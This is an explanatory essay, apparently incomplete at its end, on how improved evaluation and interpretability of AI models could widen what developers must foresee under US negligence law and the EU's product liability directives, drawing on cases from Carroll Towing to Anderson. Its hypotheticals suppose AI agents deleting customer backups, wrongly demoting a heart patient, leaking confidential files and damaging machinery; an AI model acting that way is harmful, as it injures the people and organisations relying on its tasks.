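# How better prediction of AI model behavior could raise what developers must foresee

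## What does negligence law require a developer to foresee?

Negligence is the part of private law that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. In the United States it comes mostly from state court decisions, and it covers almost any activity that can injure someone, including driving, surgery and releasing an AI model. Courts generally limit liability to foreseeable harms, because nobody can guard against a danger that no sensible person would have anticipated. A harm is foreseeable when a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated something of that general kind.

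The harms a reasonable person can foresee depend on the tools available for predicting them. Companies that develop AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them before release, and researchers are learning to interpret the computations inside them. As these methods improve, a harm that would once have seemed unforeseeable may come to seem like one a careful developer would have foreseen. Better prediction could therefore increase a developer's legal exposure even when its new model is no more dangerous than the last, and some developers might then prefer not to investigate their models' risks.

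Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes American regulation of AI models before release as weak. For now, that leaves developers subject mainly to tort law, which covers civil wrongs for which courts award damages. Injured people can sue for negligence, and they can also sue under product liability, where the central question is whether a product was defective. Abungu's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026) concentrates on negligence partly because a plaintiff can bring that claim whether or not a court regards an AI system as a product.

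### Why a model can surprise its developer

Conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote, including any mistakes in them. A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs, and no programmer writes its details. Developers choose an architecture, a body of data and a training procedure, which then adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs fit the data. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, developers specify a reward and let the model try out strategies for earning it. The difference between what developers specify and how the model behaves matters most for agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. An agent might delete a customer's backups even though nobody at the company wrote an instruction to do so, and the developer may learn of this tendency only by watching the model at work.

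An evaluation, or eval, is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers publish many of the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a model and describes its tests and known risks. Interpretability methods examine a model's internal computations rather than only its outputs. Interpretability remains hard, in part because, as Abungu notes, a single neuron in a large model often encodes several unrelated concepts.

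### Duty, breach and proximate cause

Abungu imagines a hospital that lets an AI agent schedule its operations. The agent wrongly pushes a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. To recover damages from the developer, the family would have to establish the five elements of negligence:

- Duty: the developer owed people like the patient reasonable care.
- Breach: its conduct fell below the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonable person with the defendant's expertise.
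- Factual causation: the patient would have survived but for the breach.
- Proximate cause: the death was close enough in kind to the risk that made the conduct careless.
- Injury: the patient suffered actual harm.

Factual causation and injury concern what happened, while duty, breach and proximate cause depend in part on what somebody could have anticipated. Courts call this foreseeability in all three, but use it for a somewhat different purpose in each.

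A judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty, and a ruling that there was none ends the lawsuit before a jury hears it. In *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, Zipursky (2009) found that 47 states gave foreseeability a significant role in deciding duty. The American Law Institute, a private body whose Restatements summarize American law, disapproves of this practice. It argues that small changes in the facts can greatly alter how much risk a person could have foreseen, so juries should decide what was foreseeable. Arizona's supreme court adopted that position in 2007 and a few other states have joined it, but according to Abungu, most states still treat foreseeability as relevant to duty.

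The jury normally decides whether a defendant breached the duty of care. Jurors consider how likely and how severe the foreseeable harms were and what precautions were available, rather than whether the defendant could have foreseen the exact injury. Abungu borrows an example from the torts scholar Jonathan Cardi in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. They owe very different damages, but they are equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

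Proximate cause is also mainly a jury question. Jurors compare the injury that actually occurred with the risk that made the conduct careless. In the standard illustration, which Zipursky takes from the Restatement, a father gives his child a loaded gun and the child drops it on somebody's foot. Handing over the gun was negligent because the child might fire it. An unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much, so the father is not liable for the foot injury, even though anyone could foresee that a child might drop something heavy. A claim can also fail on proximate cause if the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events or if the injured person was outside the foreseeable zone of danger.

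The same limit would protect an AI developer. Suppose a company releases an agent after tests have shown that it sometimes sends confidential files to the wrong people. If the agent instead overheats a boiler and someone is burned, those test results alone would not make the company liable. The plaintiff would have to show that releasing the agent was careless given the risk of an accident like this one.

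### What a developer should have known

Courts consider what a defendant knew or should have known, so it is no defense that the danger never occurred to the defendant. Lawyers call the second part constructive knowledge. The standard is objective and based on a reasonable person. Rane (2024) explains in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* that this is different from the average person, since average drivers sometimes text at the wheel and a reasonable driver does not. Rane's example of a defendant who fell short is the English case of Vaughan v. Menlove (1837), in which a man built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbor repeatedly warned him that it was a fire hazard, and he said he would chance it. He may have honestly trusted his own judgment, but that was not a defense.

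Negligence law holds experts to a higher standard. A court compares a surgeon with other competent surgeons, and it would compare an AI developer with other competent AI developers, who can be expected to know about failures that would surprise a layperson. Reasonable care can also include investigating how likely an injury is, a principle long applied in other industries.

The date matters as much as the expertise, since courts judge a defendant on the information available when it acted. Justice Groban (2026) emphasized this in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, writing for the Supreme Court of California. The plaintiffs had taken an HIV drug and suffered kidney, bone or tooth injuries. They argued that its maker, Gilead, had carelessly delayed a successor it knew to be safer, not that the drug itself was defective. When Gilead decided to stop developing the successor, the comparison between the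 two drugs in humans rested on a 14-day trial with 30 subjects. The court held that Gilead owed no duty to continue, partly because manufacturers as a class could not reliably know before large late-stage trials that the new drug was safer, and so could not foresee that delay would injure users of the old one. A dissenting justice would have left the question of knowledge to the fact-finder.

The ruling should be read narrowly. It concerned a drug that Gilead had not yet brought to market, and it rested partly on policy, including the fear of distorting research. A company whose own released agent does damage is in a different position. But Groban tied foreseeability to what a particular stage of testing can reveal, and that reasoning can also work against defendants. If a two-week trial could have settled which drug was safer, the court would have lost this ground for its decision.

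### The Hand formula

The best-known answer to how much care a foreseeable risk requires comes from a shipping accident. On January 4, 1944, six barges broke loose from a Manhattan pier. One of them, the Anna C, drifted against a tanker. The tanker's propeller tore a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee, whose job was to look after the Anna C, had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help from two nearby tugs, whose pumps would have kept the barge afloat.

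Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the owner was careless to leave the barge unattended. He made the answer depend on three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is careless when

B < P × L

that is, when the precaution costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Hand put no figures into the formula. He pointed to the short January days and the wartime bustle of the harbor, where crews were constantly shifting barges about, and concluded that the owner should have had somebody aboard during daylight working hours. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking. It bore none of the loss from the collision itself, which a bargee could not have prevented.

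The current Restatement keeps the three quantities but does not put them in a formula. Its text, reproduced in H2O's online casebook chapter *Breach of Duty*, lists the primary factors as the "foreseeable likelihood" of harm, its "foreseeable severity", and the burden of precautions. The word "foreseeable" means that conduct is judged by the estimate a reasonable person would have made beforehand, not by the true probability that emerges later. Zipursky points out that B, the burden of precautions, needs the same qualification. If a builder could have made a fireplace safer with a cheap, specially engineered resin, it surely matters whether a reasonable architect of the time could have discovered the resin. For AI developers, this means that research can change either side of the inequality, by exposing a larger risk or by making a safeguard cheaper.

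A simple hypothetical shows how the quantities fit together. Suppose that an AI agent does serious damage in 1 of every 10 million tasks, that it performs 100 million tasks a month, and that each incident causes $50,000 of loss. Assume too that the damage is physical, to machinery or stock for example, because courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss. Then:

100,000,000 tasks ÷ 10,000,000 = 10 incidents a month

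10 incidents × 12 months × $50,000 = $6 million a year

Under the formula, a developer would be careless to omit a safeguard that stopped every incident and cost less than $6 million a year. If the safeguard stopped only half the incidents, the threshold would be $3 million. The cost must include everything lost by using the safeguard, such as faster service or useful tasks that the agent no longer completes.

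The hypothetical also shows why a tiny failure rate is not much of a defense by itself. The expected loss is only half a cent per task, and any single task is almost certain to go well. But if incidents are independent, the chance of a month without one is about 1 in 22,000. A developer that knew the rate could hardly call the next incident a surprise, even if it could not say which customer would be harmed. It is harder to say whether a developer that did not know the rate should have known it.

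Scholars disagree about how much of negligence law the formula captures. According to Perry (2024), the predominant view is that liability under the formula aims to encourage efficient conduct. Zipursky thinks this is badly mistaken as an account of what negligence means. On his view, the three quantities can help a person who wants to be careful, but the legal test is what a reasonably prudent person would do, and a jury decides that. Jurors may first ask whether it was fair to expect someone in the defendant's position to anticipate such a thing at all. A higher known probability makes inaction harder to defend on either view, but on Zipursky's, a calculation that favors the developer need not persuade a jury.

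### How general a description?

Almost any accident can be called foreseeable or unforeseeable, depending on how specifically it is described. Every developer expects that an agent may take harmful actions, but nobody predicted that this agent would demote this patient because of how its planning process interacted with this hospital's data. Plaintiffs naturally prefer general descriptions and defendants prefer specific ones, and courts have no formula for deciding how specific the description should be.

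The choice can decide a case. In the hospital example, Abungu considers a state where judges examine duty in close factual detail. There the developer could argue that no reasonable company would have anticipated this precise failure, and it might win on summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Under the categorical approach that Abungu recommends for personal injuries, the same claim would go forward as long as the patient's death resulted from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction.

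California courts already describe the defendant's conduct broadly when deciding duty. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a truck driver had stopped beside a freeway to eat a snack, in an area marked for emergency parking only. Another motorist veered off the road at high speed, hit the trailer and died. A jury assigned 90 percent of the fault to the motorist and 10 percent to the truck driver. An appeals court threw out the verdict against the truck driver, partly because it thought such a collision too remote to foresee. The state Supreme Court restored the verdict. It held that a judge deciding duty should look at the "category of negligent conduct", here stopping alongside a freeway, and that a collision was foreseeable at that level because vehicles do leave freeways and hit things. The jury was to weigh the details when deciding breach, causation and shares of fault, including that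 the truck stood 16 feet from the traffic lane and that the motorist had probably fallen asleep or been taken ill.

Broad categories do not always favor plaintiffs. Groban applied the same method to Gilead and found the harm unforeseeable for the whole category. A general description of the risk also does little to help a plaintiff prove breach. The common knowledge that agents sometimes do damage does not provide a value for P or point to a particular precaution. A developer can concede the general risk and still argue that it took reasonable care against a danger of unknown size.

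A developer with more specific knowledge would find that position difficult to defend. Suppose an evaluation of the hypothetical agent had put its failure rate at 1 in 10 million and traced nearly all the incidents to tasks in which it operated machinery remotely. A plaintiff with a wrecked machine could then name the missing precaution, a human approval step for those tasks, and compare its cost with most of the $6 million a year in harm.

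## How have courts decided what an industry should have known?

The developer in the last example already had the evaluation in its files. If nobody had run one, the plaintiff would have to show that a reasonable developer would have known of the danger anyway, or would have run a test that revealed it. Courts developed the rules for such arguments in cases about anesthetics, asbestos, tugboats and eye examinations.

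### Knowledge at the time

On October 13, 1947, two men received spinal anesthetics for minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield, England. The anesthetics left both men paralyzed from the waist down. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the England and Wales Court of Appeal had to decide whether anyone at the hospital had been negligent.

The anesthetic came in sealed glass ampoules. The hospital's anesthetists worried that a needle might pick up germs from the outside of the glass, so they stored the ampoules in phenol, a disinfectant. Phenol seeped into two ampoules through cracks too fine to see. The anesthetist, Dr. Graham, knew that phenol would do severe damage in the spine and had inspected each ampoule for cracks, but he did not know that an invisible crack could let liquid through.

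If the staff had dyed the phenol a deep color, a dangerous leak would probably have been obvious. Some hospitals already did this, and Lord Justice Somervell remarked that it would have required no more of the doctor than speaking a sentence. In terms of the Hand formula, the burden was close to zero and the possible loss was enormous. The men still lost their case, because a competent anesthetist in 1947 would have thought that a careful inspection had removed the danger. British anesthetists first learned otherwise from a textbook published in 1951. Lord Justice Denning said that the court must not look at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". He added that hospitals which kept up the practice after the textbook's warning could not complain if a court found them negligent.

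The same conduct that was careful in 1947 would therefore have been negligent a few years later, although the glass and the phenol were no more dangerous. American courts are not bound by an English decision, but they apply the same principle, as Groban did when he asked what Gilead could have learned from an early trial.

The principle is hard on the first people to be hurt. The injuries to these two men revealed the danger, and the men received no compensation. Denning recognized this hardship, but he feared that doctors who had to pay for every misfortune would think more of their own safety than of their patients.

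### The manufacturer as expert

Graham had to know what other competent anesthetists knew. American courts hold manufacturers to a higher standard, and the leading example comes from asbestos litigation.

In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, upheld a jury verdict that held manufacturers of asbestos insulation liable for failing to warn Clarence Borel. Borel installed industrial insulation from 1936 to 1969, and at the end of a day's work he blew asbestos dust out of his nostrils by the handful. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his fellow workers believed it dissolved in the lungs. He developed asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and then mesothelioma, a cancer, and died before his case came to trial.

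Judge Wisdom's opinion traces what medicine knew about asbestosis and when. An English doctor described a case in a textile worker in 1924, and by the mid-1930s experts universally accepted the hazard. Reports of the disease in American insulation workers go back to 1934. But a survey of insulation workers in Navy shipyards, published in 1945, found only three cases and called the work relatively safe. The survey examined most of the workers too early to find much disease, because 95 percent of them had been in the trade for less than ten years and asbestosis usually takes between ten and twenty-five years to appear.

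The court held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. They had to keep up with scientific discoveries and test their own products as thoroughly as the danger warranted, rather than wait for others to warn of harm. According to the summary in the *Environmental Law Reporter* (1973), these companies had not tested their products for harmful effects and had ignored knowledge that had been public for more than 30 years.

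*Borel* was a product liability case, and the jury found for the plaintiff on strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. But the duty to warn covered only dangers that an expert could reasonably have foreseen, so the opinion is also a guide to negligence. It matters to AI developers because it held that manufacturers have a duty to test their products. A doctor can usually meet the legal standard by reading published research, but a manufacturer may have to do new research, since nobody else is as well placed to study the product.

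### When the whole industry is behind

Companies often defend themselves by saying they did what everyone else did. The usual answer comes from another of Learned Hand's shipping cases, the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932).

In March 1928 two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight in fair weather. A gale blew up the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank off New Jersey. Government radio broadcasts had forecast the strengthening wind. Four other tows put into the breakwater, and the masters who testified had received the morning forecast or its equivalent. The Montrose and the Hooper missed the forecasts because the only radios aboard belonged to the crews and did not work.

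In *The T. J. Hooper*, a tug owner that had not supplied its tugs with radios could say it had followed the ordinary practice of the trade, because only one towing line supplied them. Judge Learned Hand replied that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end say what prudence requires. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. But Hand's decision did not have to rest on such a bold principle, because some tugs had radios and others did not, so there was no settled custom. In that situation, he explained, a court could say that those who thought the device necessary were right, and "the others too slack".

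The tug case differs from *Roe* because the tug owners knew about the danger. Every tug owner knew about storms, and the radio was a better way of avoiding them. In *Roe*, some hospitals dyed their phenol, but the court refused to infer negligence from that fact alone. Graham had never heard of deep dyeing as a precaution, and he had no reason to look for one against a kind of crack that he did not know existed. A competitor's safeguard is therefore strong evidence against a company that knows what the safeguard is for, but much weaker if the company reasonably does not know.

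Hand's rule also has a large exception. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) explains that courts generally judge doctors and lawyers by customary care, so a jury may ask only whether the defendant departed from the profession's practices. Choi justifies this treatment for occupations that depend on subjective judgment, carry a high risk of bad outcomes and perform a vital service. Choi doubts that the people who build AI models belong in this group, because in 2024 AI services were not yet essential to society and deep-learning methods seemed likely to bring experts closer to agreement than conventional software had. The first reason weakens as more people come to depend on AI. For now, a developer has no established claim to the protection that doctors have, and it would be unwise to count on defending a skipped test by showing that competitors skip it too.

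Even doctors have occasionally lost that protection. Barbara Helling went to two ophthalmologists for nearsightedness in 1959, and they fitted her with contact lenses. She came back repeatedly over the following years with troubles they blamed on the lenses. In October 1968 one of them, Dr. Carey, measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease in which rising pressure destroys the optic nerve. She was 32 and had lost nearly all her peripheral vision. Carey thought she had probably had the disease for at least ten years.

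In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine eye pressure tests for glaucoma in patients under 40. Carey put the incidence in that group at about 1 in 25,000, compared with 2 to 3 percent among older people. The jury found for the doctors, but the Supreme Court of Washington reversed. It quoted Hand's statement that a whole calling may lag in adopting new devices, held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, and ordered a new trial only on damages. The court reasoned that the test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, involved no judgment, and would have caught the disease in time.

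The doctors in *Helling* knew about glaucoma and had the instrument for detecting it. They didn't know whether this patient had the disease, but they could have found out in a few moments. A developer may be in a similar position if it knows that agents sometimes misuse a tool and has a test for that misuse, but has never run the test on its own model.

### What the critics of *Helling* object to

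The court did not use the incidence figures to calculate the cost of finding one case. Doctors would have to test about 25,000 younger patients to find one, but only 33 to 50 older patients. At an illustrative $5 per test, finding a case would cost $125,000 among younger patients and at most $250 among older ones. The larger sum might still be worth paying to save someone's sight, so the Hand formula could have supported the decision. But the formula requires counting the cost of testing everyone, and the majority wrote mainly about the one patient who turned out to be ill. It considered that patient "entitled to the same protection" as patients over 40.

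The majority also didn't address false alarms. Justice Utter, who agreed with the result, noted that a high reading calls for further tests to confirm or rule out the disease. If 1 percent of healthy young patients had a high reading, again only an assumption, doctors would have to do further tests on about 250 healthy patients for every real case.

Utter was mainly uncomfortable with calling the doctors negligent. They had done everything their profession prescribed, and judges without medical training were now attaching moral blame to them. He thought the court was really choosing which of two blameless parties should bear the loss, and that its decision came close to strict liability. Two other justices joined his opinion.

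Few courts elsewhere have followed *Helling*. In 1975 the Washington legislature passed a statute tying the standard of care to the skill and learning of the profession, but the state supreme court ruled in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979) that the principle of *Helling* had survived. *Helling* is most persuasive where a test is cheap, harmless and conclusive and the injury is irreversible, and many AI evaluations would not meet that description.

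### Judging after the event

Courts may instruct jurors to consider only what a defendant could have known beforehand, but jurors already know the outcome. This can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to regard an outcome as more predictable once one knows it happened. Denning warned about this bias in *Roe*, and psychologists have since measured it.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked people about precautions a city could take against a flood that might damage riverside property. One group decided in advance whether the city should take them, as if at an administrative hearing. Another saw parallel evidence as if at a trial after a flood, and decided whether the city had been negligent in not taking them. Three quarters of the first group thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precautions. A majority of the second group found the city negligent for going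 without them, and that group also gave higher estimates of how probable the flood had been. A third group went through a procedure meant to reduce hindsight bias, but it made no significant difference.

The participants were not real jurors deliberating over a real claim, so the size of the effect in court is uncertain. The effect is still a problem for any developer whose model has done something bizarre, because a failure that no one on the safety team had imagined can seem obvious once a lawyer has laid out the steps that led to it. A forecast written before release could help jurors see the risk as it looked then, but it would help the developer only if it gave the failure a low probability and the work behind it was sound.

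### Three meanings of "state of the art"

Defendants often say that they met the state of the art, and lawyers use the phrase in at least three senses. The tugs of 1928 illustrate all of them:

- Custom is what most of an industry does. Most coastal lines supplied no radios, so the owner of the Montrose and the Hooper met this standard.
- Best available practice is the safest method that somebody has shown to be workable at a reasonable cost. One line did supply radios, so the owner fell short.
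- The limit of knowledge is what anyone could have discovered with the science of the day. This would have excused the owner only if nobody could have known that a gale was coming, and the radio was forecasting one.

Evidence of custom does not show the limit of knowledge, though a company can easily present it as if it did. If a developer shows that none of its competitors ran a particular evaluation, it has established the custom among developers, but not whether the evaluation was feasible or would have revealed the danger. Under Hand's rule, those facts matter most.

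### Risks nobody could have known

A defendant is not liable in negligence for a danger that no one could have known about at the time. The position is less clear in product liability. If a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product however careful it was, then arguably its ignorance of the danger should be no defense either, even if no one else knew.

The New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that argument in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982). The plaintiffs had suffered from exposure to asbestos, and the manufacturers answered that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold it. That claim was seriously disputed, and a federal judge in Texas had concluded that the industry could be charged with knowledge from as early as the mid-1930s. The New Jersey ruling made the dispute irrelevant. According to the *Environmental Law Reporter* (1983), the court held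 that blame had no place in strict liability, so it would impute knowledge of the hazard to the manufacturers regardless of what was scientifically knowable at the time.

The court also had practical reasons. Manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries through their prices, and a trial about what scientists might have discovered decades earlier would be expensive and confusing. The limit of knowledge also depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, so making companies pay for undiscovered hazards gives them a reason to look for them. That last argument is still relevant to AI, where developers fund much of the research into their own models' behavior.

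The New Jersey Supreme Court retreated from *Beshada* within two years, in *Feldman v. Lederle* (1984). A woman had sued over Declomycin, an antibiotic that discolored her teeth when she was a child. The manufacturer said this side effect was unknown when it distributed its literature. According to the *Environmental Law Reporter*, doctors began to complain about the drug in mid-1963, and the company added warnings by the end of that year. The court held that the duty to warn covered only what a manufacturer knew or should have known, and it confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances. But it required the manufacturer to prove that the information was not reasonably available at the time. The party with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is incomplete, so who bears that burden can matter as much as the rule itself.

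The Supreme Court of California took up the question in another asbestos case, *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991). Carl Anderson had worked as an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976, near people installing and removing insulation. The trial judge refused to let the manufacturers present evidence that the danger had been unknowable. Justice Panelli ruled that they could present it, reasoning that a company cannot warn of a danger that nobody is able to know about. Without this limit, a manufacturer would become the insurer of everyone who used its product. Manufacturers could not easily buy insurance against this liability, because insurers have no basis for setting a premium on an unknown hazard.

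Panelli insisted that this did not turn strict liability into negligence. Suppose a manufacturer's own tests find no danger, but the wider scientific community has found one. A reasonable company might trust its own results and give no warning, and that could be a good defense in a negligence case. The defense would fail under strict liability, because the company must warn of any risk that was knowable from the best scientific knowledge generally recognized at the time. An AI developer could be in the same position if its internal evaluations were reassuring but outside researchers had published evidence of a failure.

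Justice Mosk thought the distinction made little difference in practice, since under either theory the plaintiff wins only if the company knew or should have known of the danger. He proposed instead that if plaintiffs could prove the company actually knew, the judge could exclude evidence about the general state of knowledge as irrelevant. Justice Broussard pointed to a different limit on the ruling. He wrote that what the manufacturer could have known may not matter when plaintiffs argue that a product's design was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. His example was a woman who developed toxic shock syndrome from the ordinary use of a tampon.

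Most states agree with *Anderson* about warnings, and the American Law Institute adopted much the same position in its Restatement (Third) of product liability law in 1998. The Restatement limits claims about warnings and design to foreseeable risks. Its commentary treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, even if the seller did not do that testing. The Restatement keeps liability without fault for manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its intended design, such as a bottle with flawed glass. European law deals with undiscoverable defects through a separate defense.

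Under these rules, courts normally consider what was knowable when the product was sold or distributed. In an earlier case about prescription drugs, the California court worried that companies would stop developing new products if later scientific advances could increase their liability for old ones. The relevant date is less clear for AI, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers supplies it again with every use. A plaintiff could argue that the developer should be judged by what was knowable on the day of the injury, which may be many months after release.

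### No separate claim for failing to test

Although *Borel* recognized a duty to test, many American courts do not let an injured person sue over a missing test alone. They treat testing as part of the duties to design a product carefully and to warn of its dangers, so a plaintiff has to prove a design or warning claim and use the missing test as evidence.

In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), a California appeals court refused to recognize an independent duty to carry out long-term tests on silicone breast implants. The alleged link between the manufacturer's conduct and the plaintiff's injury depended on what a study that nobody had done would have found, and the court knew of no California doctrine that would impose liability on that basis.

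Much of the argument is therefore about causation. The plaintiff must show what a reasonable test would have found, and that the result would have required the company to act in a way that prevented the injury. That was easy to show in *Helling*, because a pressure test would have detected the glaucoma while it was still treatable. An asbestos company, by contrast, would have learned little by repeating the 1945 shipyard survey.

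The hypothetical agent that causes serious damage in 1 of every 10 million tasks presents the same difficulty. An evaluation of 10,000 ordinary tasks would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a failure, so the developer could fairly say that running it would have changed nothing. The plaintiff would do better to propose a test of remote machinery operation, where nearly all the failures occurred. If such tasks made up 1 in 1,000 of the total, their failure rate would be roughly 1 in 10,000, and an evaluation of 10,000 of them would have had about a 63 percent chance of exposing the problem.

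## What does European product liability law say about undiscoverable defects?

The European Union's *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) made manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of carelessness. But a manufacturer could escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, which lawyers call the development-risk defense. The directive was a compromise on whether manufacturers should pay for dangers nobody could have known about, a question on which American courts disagreed in the 1980s.

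An EU directive requires member states to pass laws with certain content. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 Directive and expressly treats software as a product, which brings in AI systems. It keeps the defense for undiscoverable defects but changes the date used to apply it. The new rules cover products that reach the EU market from December 9, 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products launched that day under neither directive, but the EU corrected it in May 2026. Models released before December 9 stay under the old Directive unless a later update changes them substantially.

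### Which harms and defects count

A claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges consider whether the product can keep learning after its release. Warnings have limited value, because the Directive's recitals (its opening explanatory paragraphs), as published by the Council of the EU, rule out escaping liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. So a developer could not make a dangerous model legally safe by describing the danger in its system card.

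The Directive covers a narrower range of harms than negligence does. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used for work. If the hypothetical agent wrecked a factory machine and injured a worker, the worker could claim under the Directive, but the factory owner could not claim for the machine.

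Incorrect information may also fall outside the rules. In *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an expert opinion for the German parliament, Wagner (2026) argues that a chatbot's grossly mistaken medical advice would not lead to product liability even if it made someone ill. One of the new recitals excludes information from the definition of a product, in line with an earlier ruling of the European Court of Justice. If courts agree, the Directive will matter more for what agents do than for what chatbots tell people.

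### What a manufacturer has to prove

To use the defense, a manufacturer must prove that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The main authority on this wording is the European Court of Justice's 1997 judgment in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (C-300/95).

Under the British statute implementing the 1985 Directive, liability for an undiscovered defect depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission thought this turned strict liability into negligence, because a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that it had taken the usual precautions in its industry. The Court dismissed the Commission's case because no British court had yet interpreted the statute that way, and the statute required courts to read it consistently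 with the Directive.

The Commission lost, but the Court set a demanding standard for the defense. It held that the test is the state of knowledge in general, "including the most advanced level of such knowledge", rather than the manufacturer's actual knowledge or its industry's practices. The relevant knowledge can come from outside that industry. This standard is the limit of knowledge, one of the three meanings of "state of the art" illustrated by the 1928 tugs. An AI developer would have to take account of findings from academic computer security as well as those of its competitors.

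As worded, the defense also depends on whether the defect could have been discovered, rather than whether anybody had discovered it. A European manufacturer that relies on the defense must prove that no test available at the time would have found the defect. This reverses the burden of proof in *Valentine*, the California breast implant case, where the plaintiff had to establish what a missing test would have found.

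### Secret methods and preprints

The Court added one qualification, that the knowledge must have been accessible when the manufacturer put the product into circulation. It didn't define "accessible" and left national courts to interpret the word. The new recitals repeat the word without defining it.

Suppose one laboratory has developed an interpretability method that can expose a dangerous tendency, and has kept it secret. A competitor could not have used the method, so its existence should not defeat the competitor's defense. For the laboratory itself, a court would probably decide that the method was accessible because it was in the company's own files. The laboratory might argue that the test is objective and that its secret was never part of the general state of knowledge, but this would excuse it for a defect it could have found with its own tools. The Court presumed that manufacturers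 know the current science, which stops them from pleading ignorance, and it would be odd to use that presumption to protect a manufacturer that knew more. The claimant could also sue under national negligence law, which the Directive leaves in place.

A preprint is a research paper that its authors post online before formal peer review. Anyone can read it, so a developer would struggle to call it inaccessible. The European test refers to the most advanced level of knowledge, whereas the Supreme Court of California in *Anderson* referred to generally recognized scientific knowledge. Under the European test, a single new result might therefore count before most researchers have accepted it. The developer could still argue that the result was too unreliable to be called knowledge, or that a method demonstrated on a small model would not have revealed the defect in its much larger one.

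### Knowledge that arrives after release

Suppose a company releases an agent in January 2027 and runs it on its own servers. In June, researchers publish a test that exposes a dangerous tendency in agents of this kind. In October, the agent injures someone.

Under the 1985 Directive, only the knowledge available in January would matter. The 2024 Directive also refers to the period when the product was "within the manufacturer's control", and a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply software updates. The company could have changed or withdrawn the agent at any time, so it would have to take account of the June test.

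The Directive joins the release date and the period of control with the word "or", so a developer might argue that it can choose the release date and prove only that the defect was undiscoverable then. But the relevant recital mentions only the period of control. For a product the manufacturer still controls after release, the German federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), sets the test as the knowledge available when the product left that control. If the model has never left the developer's control, the natural cut-off is the day of the injury.

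The developer can't avoid this by arguing that the defect arose only after release. Manufacturers of ordinary goods can use that defense, but not for defects caused by software, or by a lack of necessary safety updates, within their control. But releasing a safer model does not by itself make the older one defective. The claimant would still have to show that the agent fell below the level of safety people could expect.

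### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant may find it very hard to prove that a model was defective, since the developer holds most of the evidence. Under the new rules, a claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. According to the recitals, the developer may have to create documents by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. An order could therefore cover unpublished evaluation results, but it probably couldn't require the developer to run a new evaluation.

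If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption in two other situations:

- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, possibly including a rule of the EU's AI Act.
- The harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, such as a glass bottle exploding.

Another presumption covers complex technology. If a claimant still faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect, the causal link or both after disclosure, the court must presume whatever the claimant cannot prove, as long as the claimant shows that it is likely. The recitals mention machine learning and give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain an AI system's inner workings. The claimant doesn't need to explain what makes the system hard to understand.

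In Abungu's hospital example, the family might show that the agent had moved the patient down the list for no apparent medical reason, and that its records contained no explanation. If the court found a defect likely, the developer would have to rebut the presumption. It might succeed if it could trace the decision to incorrect data entered by the hospital, but it would have little evidence to present if it had no idea why its model acted as it did.

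The German chambers of commerce (DIHK) argued in *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that the disclosure duties contradict fundamental principles of German civil procedure. The presumptions may vary between countries. According to the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", and courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows this.

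### National differences

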